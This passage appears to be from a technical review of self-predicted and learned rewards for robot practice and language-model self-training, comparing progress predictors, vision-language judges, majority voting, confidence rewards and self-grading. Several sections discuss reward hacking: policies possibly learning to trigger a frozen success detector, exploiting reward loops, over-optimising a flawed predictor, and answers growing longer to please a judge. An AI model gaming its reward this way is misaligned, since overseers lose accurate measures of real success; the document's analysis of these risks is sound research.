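To test whether the forecasts carry over to unfamiliar images, the researchers trained a policy and a predictor on 80% of the real LanguageTable demonstrations and moved both to the simulator. Practice there raised the policy's success rate from about 22% to about 59%, which matched a policy trained on 80% of the simulator's own demonstrations. The predictor hadn't been trained on simulated demonstrations either, so the improvement shows that its forecasts remained useful on simulated images. The policy improved much more slowly with Uni-PaLI as the predictor.

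The researchers tested transfer from real robots to a simulator because it was easier to run. Engineers usually want the reverse, which the researchers expect to work too.

The banana task was a larger step because the demonstrations included neither a banana nor a table without blocks. The researchers removed all the blocks, put an artificial banana on the table and asked the robots to push it to places such as the left centre of the board. The task also needed a different technique, because a badly placed push makes a banana spin on the spot. After about 8 hours of practice on two robots, the policy had learned to push the banana at its middle or tips, where it doesn't spin, and the success rate had risen from about 63% to 85%.

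The banana run is the best evidence that practice can teach a robot a movement nobody demonstrated. But it started from a policy that had already practised with blocks on the real robots, and the researchers don't report how a policy trained only on demonstrations would have done. The earlier practice may account for part of the 63% at the start, or for the speed of the improvement afterwards.

The kind of goal was also familiar, since the LanguageTable instructions include moving a single block to a part of the board. The object and the way to push it were new. The predictor had probably learned what a banana looks like from pretraining on web data, but not how long it takes to push one across a table.

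### What came from outside the model

The real robots needed an operator nearby to put blocks back when they fell off the table, and to rearrange them if three to five minutes had passed without a reset. The operator could also end an episode early. These interventions gave the model no information about whether it had succeeded, but they kept the robots practising on tasks they could complete. Putting a block back takes seconds, but cleaning up after a robot that spills liquids or breaks things would take more work.

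In the insertion task, the bonus for true success also came from outside the model. Ghasemipour and colleagues report no run without it, so the result doesn't show how much the policy would have improved from the forecasts alone. Other simulated runs may also have used outside information. The researchers introduce their success detector for settings without a true success signal, such as the real robots, which suggests that the simulator detected when simulated episodes had succeeded.

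The researchers also don't explain who or what determined the success rates on the real robots. If the frozen detector did, the 87–88% is itself self-predicted, and part of the gain could come from the policy getting better at triggering the detector. The similar gain in simulation, where a true success signal exists, makes this less likely to explain the whole improvement.

Even an accurate success rate doesn't show whether a robot has started failing in a different way. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot policy on a different kind of learned reward. The policy's success at opening the requested drawer rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which it opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. The equivalent error on LanguageTable would be pushing the wrong block, which Ghasemipour and colleagues don't report separately.

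### When practice goes on too long

Ghasemipour and colleagues observed that a policy's success rate can fall if training continues after it peaks, but they don't say how far or how soon. They suggest better stopping rules or penalties that adapt during training to keep the policy from over-optimising the reward, though they leave the cause of the decline open.

The frozen predictor may wrongly rate some positions missing from the demonstrations as close to completing the task. The policy would then learn to reach those positions, and the predicted reward would keep rising while true success fell. This would be collapse, as in language models that train on their own wrong majority answers.

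The policy might also gradually lose skills without exploiting any error in the forecasts, because REINFORCE updates are noisy and this method has no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. In that case, the predicted reward should fall along with success.

Plotting the predicted reward next to true success in the simulator would help distinguish these explanations. Ghasemipour and colleagues plot success rates and, for the insertion task, episode lengths, but not the predicted reward. Research on other robots offers little help so far. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot behaviour, says the question of how far a policy can be optimised against a learned checker is "largely undeveloped" in robotics.

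In simulation, the researchers ended practice when the success rate seemed to level off. A robot with only its own forecasts can't do this, because wrong forecasts may indicate progress while its actual success rate falls. Someone still has to measure real success from time to time, even if nobody labels the training episodes.

### What later projects kept and changed

The project ended in April 2024 because the lead author changed institutions, leaving some experiments unfinished. The most important one would have repeated the insertion task on a real two-armed Aloha robot. The team had 3D-printed the parts, collected demonstrations and trained a starting policy that worked reasonably well. But their original system computed actions on a remote server and could control a robot at most five times per second, while Aloha needed ten. They built a version that ran the policy locally, but had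 no time left to finish the experiment. The evidence from real robots is therefore limited to pushing objects around a table.

Later projects use parts of the method, but the ones described here don't replicate it. Amin and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, also train on forecasts of the remaining steps, and their robots do much harder work, such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

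These robots had more help from people, who labelled the episodes and sometimes took over to correct a mistake. Amin and colleagues also replaced REINFORCE, which needs the probability of each action, because that probability is hard to compute for the way their policy generates movements. They instead marked recorded actions as better or worse than a threshold and trained the policy to produce the better kind, which let them keep using old data. In every round they retrained both the policy and the value function from the original pretrained checkpoints, which they found helped avoid drift. Their results support using time forecasts to guide practice, but don't show that this works without outside labels.

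Other projects separate the reward predictor from the policy. In the self-improvement loop of *SIMA 2* (2025), an agent that acts in virtual 3D worlds, one foundation model sets tasks, another carries them out and a third scores the attempts. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) trains a separate model to forecast the seconds until a task is complete, using more than 7,000 hours of recordings from many kinds of robots, simulators and people. Real robots trained online with rewards from this model succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the strongest baseline. This is independent evidence that forecasts of the remaining time make a useful reward, but it does not show whether a policy gains anything from having its own model produce them.

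## Other predictors of robot progress and their reliability

The steps-to-go predictor starts as a copy of the policy. Other reward predictors for robots share less with the policy, or nothing at all. An unrelated predictor is less likely to fail where the policy does, but someone has to supply it, and it makes its own mistakes.

### Asking a general model whether the task is done

The cheapest method needs no reward training at all. *TOPReward* (2026) gives a frozen vision-language model the video so far, with a statement that it shows a robot completing a named task, and has the model judge whether the statement is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability of the answer "True":

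$$r_t=\log p(\text{True}\mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction}).$$

A probability of 0.9 for "True" gives a reward of about −0.1, and 0.01 gives −4.6. The probability can rise long before the model would answer "True", so the reward can reflect partial progress. The researchers chose "True" because its average probability differed most between successful and failed episodes.

None of this reward comes from the policy. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that such scores are not calibrated measures of progress and often need rescaling or a threshold. The wording around the question may also affect the scores. *TOPReward* worked less well with Gemini, and its researchers think this may be partly because Gemini's interface requires a chat format.

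A vision-language model can also help a robot without scoring it. In *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a frozen model uses camera images from a simulated kitchen to name the next step for the policy, which then trains on the coached attempts that succeed. Success on 18 long tasks rose from 47.4% to 56.8%, and to 59.3% when the model received a description of the simulator's state instead of images. Training on the policy's uncoached successes added only 4.5 points.

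### Judging the change between two images

Some predictors compare images taken before and after an action. VLAC, one of the models in Zhang and colleagues' survey, outputs a positive number for progress and a negative one for a setback. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser version that outputs +1 if the newer image is closer to the goal and −1 if the older one is.

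They made this predictor from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained two others from the same model, one that rates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and one that judges whether the task is complete. All three stay frozen while a different model, the robot policy $\pi_{0.5}$, is trained, so the policy does not predict its own reward.

A reward of +1 or −1 doesn't reflect how much changed. If a robot takes five steps to lift a peg and then drops it in one, its rewards add up to +4 even though the peg is back on the table, and it could earn the same again by repeating the cycle. The simulated bicycle rode in circles because of the same kind of loophole. If the reward were instead the difference between successive values of a single forecast, the rewards would cancel over the cycle, apart from the effect of discounting.

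Comparisons can also be slow. Wu and colleagues' version took about 7 seconds per query because it writes a short explanation before it answers, whereas the progress predictor took 0.36 seconds. Even the faster predictors are hard to run at every control step, so the researchers queried them every 10 steps and repeated the last reward in between.

### Training a separate judge

A general model can learn to judge robots better from examples, but most robot recordings show only successes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures from these recordings in two ways. They kept a video but changed its instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper into a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Together with real failures from another dataset, this gave them 45,072 training examples, each scored from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect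 completion). They used these examples to train the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL to score whole episodes.

On a separate test set of 2,831 episodes, all checked by people, the 8-billion-parameter predictor was off by 0.67 points on average, the smallest error among 22 models. GPT-5 mini, a general model from 2025, was off by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained for robotics, by 0.91. Errors varied widely between robots. On recordings from one two-armed robot, the 8-billion-parameter predictor was off by 1.39 points.

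Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks with three different rewards. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |

The RoboReward predictor was not trained further for these tasks, so a reward from outside the policy can work without new labels for each task. But the gap between it and the human judge was 25 percentage points on the monkey task.

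The value function in RECAP, Amin and colleagues' training method, is also a separate network from the policy, but the vision-language components of both come from Google's Gemma 3 family (670 million parameters for the value function and 4 billion for the policy). The two networks may therefore share some blind spots, although the value function also learns from people's success labels.

RECAP can work without a person correcting the robot's movements. In one experiment, four robots folded T-shirts and shorts on their own for two rounds of 300 episodes each, and the number of garments they folded per hour rose by about 50%. In another, training removed the mistake of folding a shirt with its collar facing down, and the policy reached 97% success after two rounds of 600 episodes. People still had to reset the scenes, and Amin and colleagues call the system "not fully autonomous".

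### Comparing an attempt with past successes

A robot policy already contains a visual encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into lists of numbers called features. Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose using it to judge the robot's results as well. A frozen copy of the encoder processes the last image of each successful demonstration, and the program stores the resulting features as references. After a new attempt, it finds the $k$ references closest to the new features $z$ and computes their average squared distance:

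$$d_g(z)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{u\in\mathcal N_k(z)}\|z-u\|^2,\qquad s_g(z)=\exp\!\big(-d_g(z)/\tau_g\big).$$

Here $g$ is the task, $\mathcal N_k(z)$ is the set of closest references, and $s_g$ is the score, which equals 1 for a perfect match. A smaller constant $\tau_g$ makes the score stricter. At a distance of 0.2, the score is 0.67 if $\tau_g=0.5$ and 0.14 if $\tau_g=0.1$.

The robot receives its reward at the end of the attempt, at time $T$:

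$$r_T=q_T\,\min_{j=0,\dots,m-1}s_g(z_{T-j}).$$

The minimum runs over the last $m$ images, so the reward isn't high if the cube only passes through the right place. The factor $q_T$ sets the reward to zero if the images are missing or out of date, or if the attempt broke the rules of the test.

The features come entirely from the policy's own encoder, while the demonstrators determine what counts as success. Reusing the encoder saves the computation of running a second vision model, but the reward can miss the same details as the policy. A cube held just above a container may produce features similar to those of a cube inside it, especially if the program averages features over the whole image and the cube fills only a small part.

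Schaffer and colleagues plan to test such near misses, but their September 2026 paper is a proposal, and they have not yet trained a robot with this reward. The paper reports a 56% success rate (28 of 50 trials) for a policy trained only by imitation, on 245 demonstrations of placing a green cube in a container. The researchers intend to leave this policy unchanged and train a second, smaller controller to correct its movements.

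The references can also come from the policy's own successes. In *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), every successful rollout gets a reward of 1. A separate video model, trained on large amounts of robot video, converts whole rollouts into features, and a failed rollout $i$ gets

$$g_i=\phi\!\left(\frac{d_i-\bar d}{\sigma_d}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is its distance from the nearest group of successes, and $\bar d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of this distance over all the failures. The function $\phi$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for smaller distances. A failure of average distance therefore always gets the same reward, whether the failures as a group were nearly successful or hopeless.

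The policy supplies the successful examples, but the video model measures the distances and the simulator determines which rollouts succeeded. Without the simulator's external reward, the method couldn't identify which attempts to imitate. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, a policy trained on one demonstration per task improved from 48.9% to 99.2% in 200 training steps. Other methods that use only the simulator's success signal had reached 96.9% to 98.0% on the same tasks, though not necessarily from equally weak policies. The partial credit for failures therefore probably explains only some of the improvement.

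### Practising in an imagined environment

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, replaced the robot's surroundings as well as its reward during practice. The policy proposes a short sequence of $H$ actions, a video model predicts what the cameras would show after each one, and a value model rates the predicted images. The advantage of the sequence is the average rating of the predicted images minus the rating of the current one:

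$$A=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}V(\hat o_{t+k})-V(o_t).$$

For example, if the current image has a value of 0.40 and the next four predictions have values of 0.42, 0.46, 0.50 and 0.54, the advantage is 0.08. If the robot drops the object halfway and the last two values fall to 0.30 and 0.26, the advantage is −0.04. The method doesn't need to predict the whole task to calculate these advantages. The policy trains on its proposed actions with the advantages as an extra input, and during later practice it receives the highest advantage to prompt good actions.

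The value model starts from the weights of $\pi_{0.5}$, which is also where the policy starts. It learns from two losses:

$$\mathcal L=\big(V(o_t)-t/T\big)^2+\big(V(o_t)-r_t-\gamma V(o_{t+1})\big)^2.$$

The first loss uses expert demonstrations to teach the model that progress rises steadily from the start of a recording to its end at time $T$. The second uses successes and failures, with $r_t$ equal to +1 at the end of a success, −1 at the end of a failure and 0 everywhere else. This loss pulls the value of each image towards that of the next, so a failure also lowers the values of the images that led up to it.

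The value model and the policy started from the same model, but the value model has since been trained on labelled outcomes. The video model was built from a robot video generator called Genie Envisioner. When the policy practises with both models, the reward includes no new real-world measurements. If the video model wrongly predicts that a jammed zip closes, the value model would reward a movement that fails on the real robot.

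Yang and colleagues limit such errors by starting each imagined rollout from a real recorded image and imagining at most two action sequences in a row. They also mix recorded data into the training. The proportion of recorded data made a large difference on the hardest task, sorting bricks from a moving conveyor belt. The policy succeeded in 5% of attempts when recorded data made up 10% of the mixture, in 50% of attempts when it made up 60%, and in 30% of attempts when it made up 90%.

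The final tests used a real two-armed robot. Yang and colleagues had no access to the newer model that Amin and colleagues used, so they also applied RECAP to $\pi_{0.5}$ for a fair comparison.

| Task | Imitation | RECAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bricks from a conveyor belt | 35% | 50% | 85% |
| Packing a backpack | 30% | 40% | 85% |
| Closing a box | 35% | 60% | 95% |

Imagined practice reduces the time needed on real robots but takes a lot of computing. Training the video model took about seven days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and adapting it to a task took three more days on eight. The method also needs people, who provided demonstrations, corrections and labelled failures before practice began.

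### When later does not mean closer

Wu and colleagues' progress predictor and the first of RISE's two losses both equate progress with the fraction of a successful recording that has elapsed, so an image halfway through counts as 50% progress. These labels are available for any video without manual annotation, but they measure time rather than how much of the task is complete.

Suppose a robot drops a cup at frame 50 of a 100-frame recording and needs until frame 70 to pick it up again. The progress label rises from 0.5 to 0.7 during those 20 frames, even though the robot has only regained what it lost. Steps-to-go labels also keep falling by one per frame during a slip, so the model can learn how many steps a slip adds only by comparing many recordings. The progress label rises at the same rate during slow, careful alignment as during fast movement. Training only on successes makes the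 model overrate risky states, as it does with steps-to-go labels.

Repeated steps cause a different problem. A robot packing three identical objects makes almost the same movement three times. A predictor that uses only one image may confuse the first grasp with the third, and would need some memory of earlier steps to tell them apart.

Adding failures to the training data helps. When Lee and colleagues left out their manufactured failures, the average error of their 4-billion-parameter predictor rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale. Leaving out only the shortened videos raised it to 1.08. Yang and colleagues found a related effect on robot performance when they tested RISE's components. The complete system sorted bricks successfully in 70% of attempts, compared with 35% without the loss that uses failures and 50% without the loss based on elapsed time. Elapsed time was therefore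 still useful when the value model also learned from failures.

Some researchers imitate setbacks by playing successful videos backwards, but a slipping cup doesn't move like a reversed video of a cup being picked up, and the reversed video shows no recovery. Wang, Niu and colleagues therefore labelled mistakes in real recordings in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (October 2026). Their dataset, ReSTEP, contains 3,156 episodes (15.7 hours) of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. In 263 episodes, the robot makes a mistake, such as dropping an object or closing its gripper on nothing, and then recovers.

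The benchmark measures how closely predictions follow a target that rises during normal work and falls during a mistake, and whether the predictions come in the right order and change smoothly. An older test compares predictions with the order of the frames, so it lowers the score of a model that correctly predicts a setback. Wang and colleagues avoid this by comparing predictions with this target instead.

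REMORA, a new predictor, keeps a running memory of past images and outputs a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. If the distribution has several peaks, the program follows the peak closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, this gave an average error of 3.3% of the full scale, compared with 6.0% when using the median of the distribution. An earlier predictor, SARM, had an error of 3.5% and ranked the images slightly better, but its estimates jumped around much more.

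These averages barely reflect performance on mistakes, because mistakes make up only about 3% of the labelled frames in the bottle recordings. Only 25 of the 120 bottle episodes in the test set contain a mistake, as does only one of the 196 parcel episodes. Every episode also ends in success, so the benchmark can't test whether a predictor recognises when an attempt can no longer succeed.

The progress targets are partly a convention. During a mistake, the target normally falls as fast as it had been rising, so the size of the drop depends on how long the mistake lasts. If a bottle takes 20 frames to fall, the target drops by about 20 frames of progress, even if the robot had spent 100 frames getting the bottle into position.

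### Accurate estimates and useful rewards

More accurate predictors often produce better policies. Lee and colleagues compared predictors at different stages of training on three simulated tasks and found a correlation of 0.83 between the accuracy of the reward and the success of the resulting policy. However, these predictors all gave the same kind of score and were used with the same learning algorithm.

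Wu and colleagues compared different kinds of predictors by using each to train the same starting policy on a new set of simulated tasks. One, Robometer, had learned from progress labels and comparisons between attempts. The simulator's reward uses information that the cameras don't provide, so it indicates roughly how much a learned reward could achieve.

| Reward during practice | Success afterwards |
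|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Untuned Qwen3-VL, rating progress | 54.4% |
| Robometer 4B | 57.4% |
| Untuned Qwen3-VL, judging completion | 57.6% |
| Wu and colleagues' progress predictor | 58.9% |
| Simulator's reward | 60.7% |

RoboReward had the lowest error on its own benchmark, but practice with it made this policy slightly worse. RoboReward was trained to score complete episodes, whereas here it scored single moments every 10 steps. However, the differences in the table are small, and Wu and colleagues trained only one policy with each reward, so repeating the training could change the ranking.

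Their own progress predictor illustrates the opposite case, in which inaccurate estimates still provide a useful reward. Its average error on held-out videos was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always predicting 0.5 would give an average error of only about 0.27 if the test images were spread evenly over the eleven levels. But a constant prediction would teach a policy nothing. The predictor correctly ordered about 80% of image pairs from the starting policy's rollouts, and correct ordering can matter more than accurate values for training a policy.

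Each of Wu and colleagues' three predictors raised the success rate a little when used alone as the reward, but a policy trained on the sum of their outputs succeeded 55.3% of the time, about the same as with no practice.

Zhang and colleagues explain why the two kinds of evidence can disagree. An accurate predictor may react too rarely, too erratically or too slowly to guide a robot. Good exploration or helpful resets can also improve a policy even when the measure of progress is poor.

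Results on one task also may not carry over to another. Wu and colleagues had real robots attempt four tasks 60 times each, scored the attempts with a progress predictor, and trained the policy to imitate the best ones. With scores from the untuned Qwen3-VL, success at pulling a tissue out of its box rose from 8% to 95%, but success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%. With scores from their tuned predictor, success on the tissue task rose slightly less, to 88%, but success rates improved on all four tasks.

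## How language models score their own answers

Researchers compute a language model's reward by comparing several of its answers to the same question, measuring its confidence in each token, or prompting it to grade what it wrote. They use these methods because a language model, unlike a robot, gets no new camera image that could correct it after it answers.

### Voting on the final answer

If $a_i$ is the final answer in the $i$-th of $N$ responses, the majority-vote reward is

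$$r_i=\mathbb{1}\Big[a_i=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a]\Big],$$

so only the most frequent answer earns anything. The name is loose. Zhao and colleagues point out that a true majority needs more than half of the votes, whereas these methods accept whichever answer leads.

Voting assumes that answers the model repeats are more likely to be correct. This is plausible in mathematics, where arithmetic errors can produce many different wrong numbers but correct solutions all reach the same answer. The assumption fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

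*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes this failure from bad luck in sampling. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 15, in half of its attempts, 12 in 35% and 9 in the rest. In about a quarter of batches of eight, 12 will get more votes than 15. With 64 answers per question, that happens about 8% of the time. But if the model's most likely answer is 12, extra samples make 12 more likely to win the vote.

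Voting takes little extra computation when it uses answers already sampled for training. Zuo and colleagues sample 64 answers for a more reliable vote, but train on only 32 of them to save computation. To count the votes, a program must find the final answer in each response and decide whether two answers match. Shafayat and colleagues leave unreadable answers out of the vote, and drop the question if no answers are readable.

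Voting requires answers that can be compared, so it can't be used for essays, or for proofs, where the argument matters more than the conclusion. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests rewriting many other questions as multiple choice so that voting still works.

A softer version pays each answer according to its share of the votes:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a_i].$$

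EMPO, a method that He and colleagues list, uses this reward but groups answers by meaning, so differently worded answers can support each other. Another method, Co-Reward, also takes a vote on a rephrased version of the question and adds a reward for matching that result. An answer that depends on the exact wording of the question then earns less.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when no answer has a clear lead. Its method rewards the leading answer only if agreement meets strict criteria, and uses negative labels to discourage unlikely answers.

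### Eight answers to one question

Suppose a model answers a question eight times. Four responses end in 12, three in 15 and one in 9. The correct answer is 15.

The majority-vote reward is 1 for the four responses that end in 12 and 0 for the other four. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each response ending in 12 gets an advantage of $(1-0.5)/0.5=+1$ and each of the others gets −1.

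With an answer key, the three answers of 15 would each get a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean reward would be 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484, so each 15 would have an advantage of +1.29 and each of the others −0.77.

With soft voting, the rewards are 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Their mean over the eight responses is 0.406 and their standard deviation is 0.121.

A toy policy can illustrate the effect of one update. It stores one score for each of the three answers and converts the scores into probabilities, which start at the sampled shares of 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. The last two columns give the shares after one gradient step of size 0.2.

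| Reward | Advantage of each 12 | Advantage of each 15 | Advantage of the 9 | New share of 12 | New share of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 46.3% | 41.4% |
| Majority vote | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 54.0% | 34.0% |
| Soft vote | +0.77 | −0.26 | −2.32 | 52.7% | 35.9% |

Soft voting still makes the wrong answer more likely, but it penalizes each 15 only about a quarter as much as majority voting does. The lone 9 receives most of the penalty. Any answer whose share is above the average reward becomes more likely, so if the remaining answers were more scattered, soft voting could make both 12 and 15 more likely.

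### What models gained from voting

Zuo and colleagues and Shafayat and colleagues both use online reinforcement learning. They differ mainly in the questions.

For each test, Zuo and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on the questions, without the answers, then measure its accuracy on the same test. Their best-known result is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba.

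| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard competition) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (easier competition) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 (500 competition problems) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

On MATH-500, the model's accuracy during training came close to that of a model trained on the same questions with the correct answers. Each trained copy also improved on the mathematics tests it hadn't trained on, so the model did more than settle on answers to particular questions.

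Some of these gains overstate the improvement in mathematics because the starting scores were low. On the easiest MATH-500 questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter version improved from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish within the limit. However, voting also helped DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been through extensive reasoning training and improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME. Other models gained much less, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

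Scores on science questions improved least. Across the six models tested on GPQA, the change ranged from −1.4 to +4.9 points. Voting among a model's answers can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, and multiple-choice questions offer few options, so wrong answers are more likely to match.

Shafayat and colleagues use a method they call Self-Rewarded Training to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of problems, then test it on others. This measures general skill better than testing on the training problems. Their training sets are 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions and 17,398 from a collection called DAPO. With each training set, the model's average accuracy on three held-out competitions peaked at roughly double its starting value.

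With the MATH and AIME problems, that peak matched the accuracy from training with an answer key. With the DAPO problems, the model reached only about 75% of the accuracy that training with an answer key eventually produced, and its accuracy then fell as training continued.

### Measuring confidence while the model writes

Certainty rewards don't compare answers. They use the probabilities that the model gives to every token in its vocabulary each time it writes one. The self-certainty reward that Zhao and colleagues use in their method, Intuitor, is

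$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is zero if the model has no preference between tokens, and rises as its preferences become stronger.

Other methods reward low entropy. Entropy, $H$, is high when many tokens are about equally likely and zero when the model is sure of one:

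$$r(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

A vocabulary of only four tokens is enough to compare the two:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.12 | −1.28 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 |
| 0.9997, 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 5.52 | −0.003 |

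Negative entropy can't rise above zero, so a model that is already nearly certain can gain little more reward from it. Self-certainty has no upper limit and keeps rising as the model assigns less probability to unlikely tokens, even though this barely changes the model's output.

The probability of the whole response is a simpler measure:

$$r(x,y)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

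The probability of a whole response depends only on the tokens the model wrote, but using it as a score strongly favours short responses. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 20 tokens has a probability of about 12%, and one of 100 tokens about 0.003%. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities removes this effect, since both responses then score −0.105. He and colleagues list methods that use each version, and another that measures the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, only within the final answer.

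All these rewards are based on the assumption that a model is more confident when it is right. Zhao and colleagues draw this from earlier findings that language models are less confident on difficult or unfamiliar questions. Running the model already produces the probabilities, so the reward takes almost no extra computation. It also doesn't require extracting a final answer, so it works for code and free text as well as mathematics.

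Because the reward depends on the whole text, responses with the same final answer can score differently. In the eight-answer example, suppose the 12s have self-certainty scores of 18, 17, 16 and 15, the 15s have 19, 16 and 14, and the 9 has 13. The mean is 16 and the standard deviation is 1.87. The three correct responses, the 15s, have advantages of +1.60, 0 and −1.07, so the update makes one more likely and another less likely. This could be useful if the model is less confident in poor reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, but it could equally penalise a good solution that is worded unusually.

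Zhao and colleagues also used online reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general model with 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 MATH problems with three different rewards. GSM8K contains school word problems, LiveCodeBench asks for working programs, and CRUXEval-O asks what a given program will output.

| Reward during training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
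| None (starting model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training on self-certainty gave slightly worse results than the other rewards in mathematics but better results on code, although none of the training problems involved programming. Zhao and colleagues think it did better on code because it rewards the whole response, not just the result. The model began to write out its reasoning before giving code, even when the prompt asked for a different format.

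The same method raised the 1.5-billion-parameter version's GSM8K score from 0.2% to 71.1%, but much of that gain must have come from learning to respond normally rather than from learning arithmetic. The starting model could barely handle chat-style prompts and often produced repetitive nonsense.

The choice of measure matters. When Zhao and colleagues replaced self-certainty with negative entropy in their own setup, training collapsed.

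### Asking the model for a grade

A model can also judge an answer in words. Yuan and colleagues give the model the question, the answer and five criteria: relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words, then gives one point for each criterion the answer meets.

This approach assumes that the model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. It can also be used for tasks that have no final answer to vote on, such as giving advice or writing prose, because a prompt can describe what makes a response good. But the model has to generate new text for every grade. Grades also vary between attempts, so Yuan and colleagues averaged three for each answer.

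The wording of the criteria had a large effect on how often the model agreed with people. Before any training in grading, the model agreed with human rankings of answer pairs 65.1% of the time with the additive criteria and 26.6% with a prompt that described five levels of quality. Training on sample gradings raised agreement with the additive criteria to 78.7%.

In 2024, most work on written grades alternated between producing data and training on it. In each round, Yuan and colleagues' model, Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each prompt, and the program skipped the prompt if all four got the same grade. For the best-graded answer $y_w$ and the worst, $y_l$, direct preference optimization (DPO) then minimised

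$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better-graded answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one, compared with the reference model. Unlike in online reinforcement learning, the answers and grades don't change until the next round.

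DPO uses only the order of the grades and ignores every answer between the best and the worst. If the model gave its highest grade to one of the 12s in the example and its lowest to the 9, the three correct answers would not affect the update.

The first round of this training used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, rose from 9.94% to 15.38% after the first round and 20.44% after the second. Its agreement with people when grading answers also rose slightly, from 78.7% to 81.7%, although the new training data contained no gradings.

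AlpacaEval used GPT-4 as the judge. Such judges tend to favor longer answers, and the trained model's answers had more than doubled in average length. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and they too preferred those from later versions of the model.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added training to improve the model's grading. An 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each answer 11 times. For the answer whose grades varied most, the model then compared pairs of its own gradings and chose the one it judged more accurate. Each comparison ran in both orders, because the model's choice could depend on which grading came first. The best and worst gradings became another training pair.

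After four rounds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same procedure without training the judge reached 35.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from having the model grade its own answers, and training it as a judge added about four points. Each round required up to 385,000 gradings for 5,000 prompts. The researchers had to favour shorter answers among those with similar grades, because answers otherwise grew longer every round.

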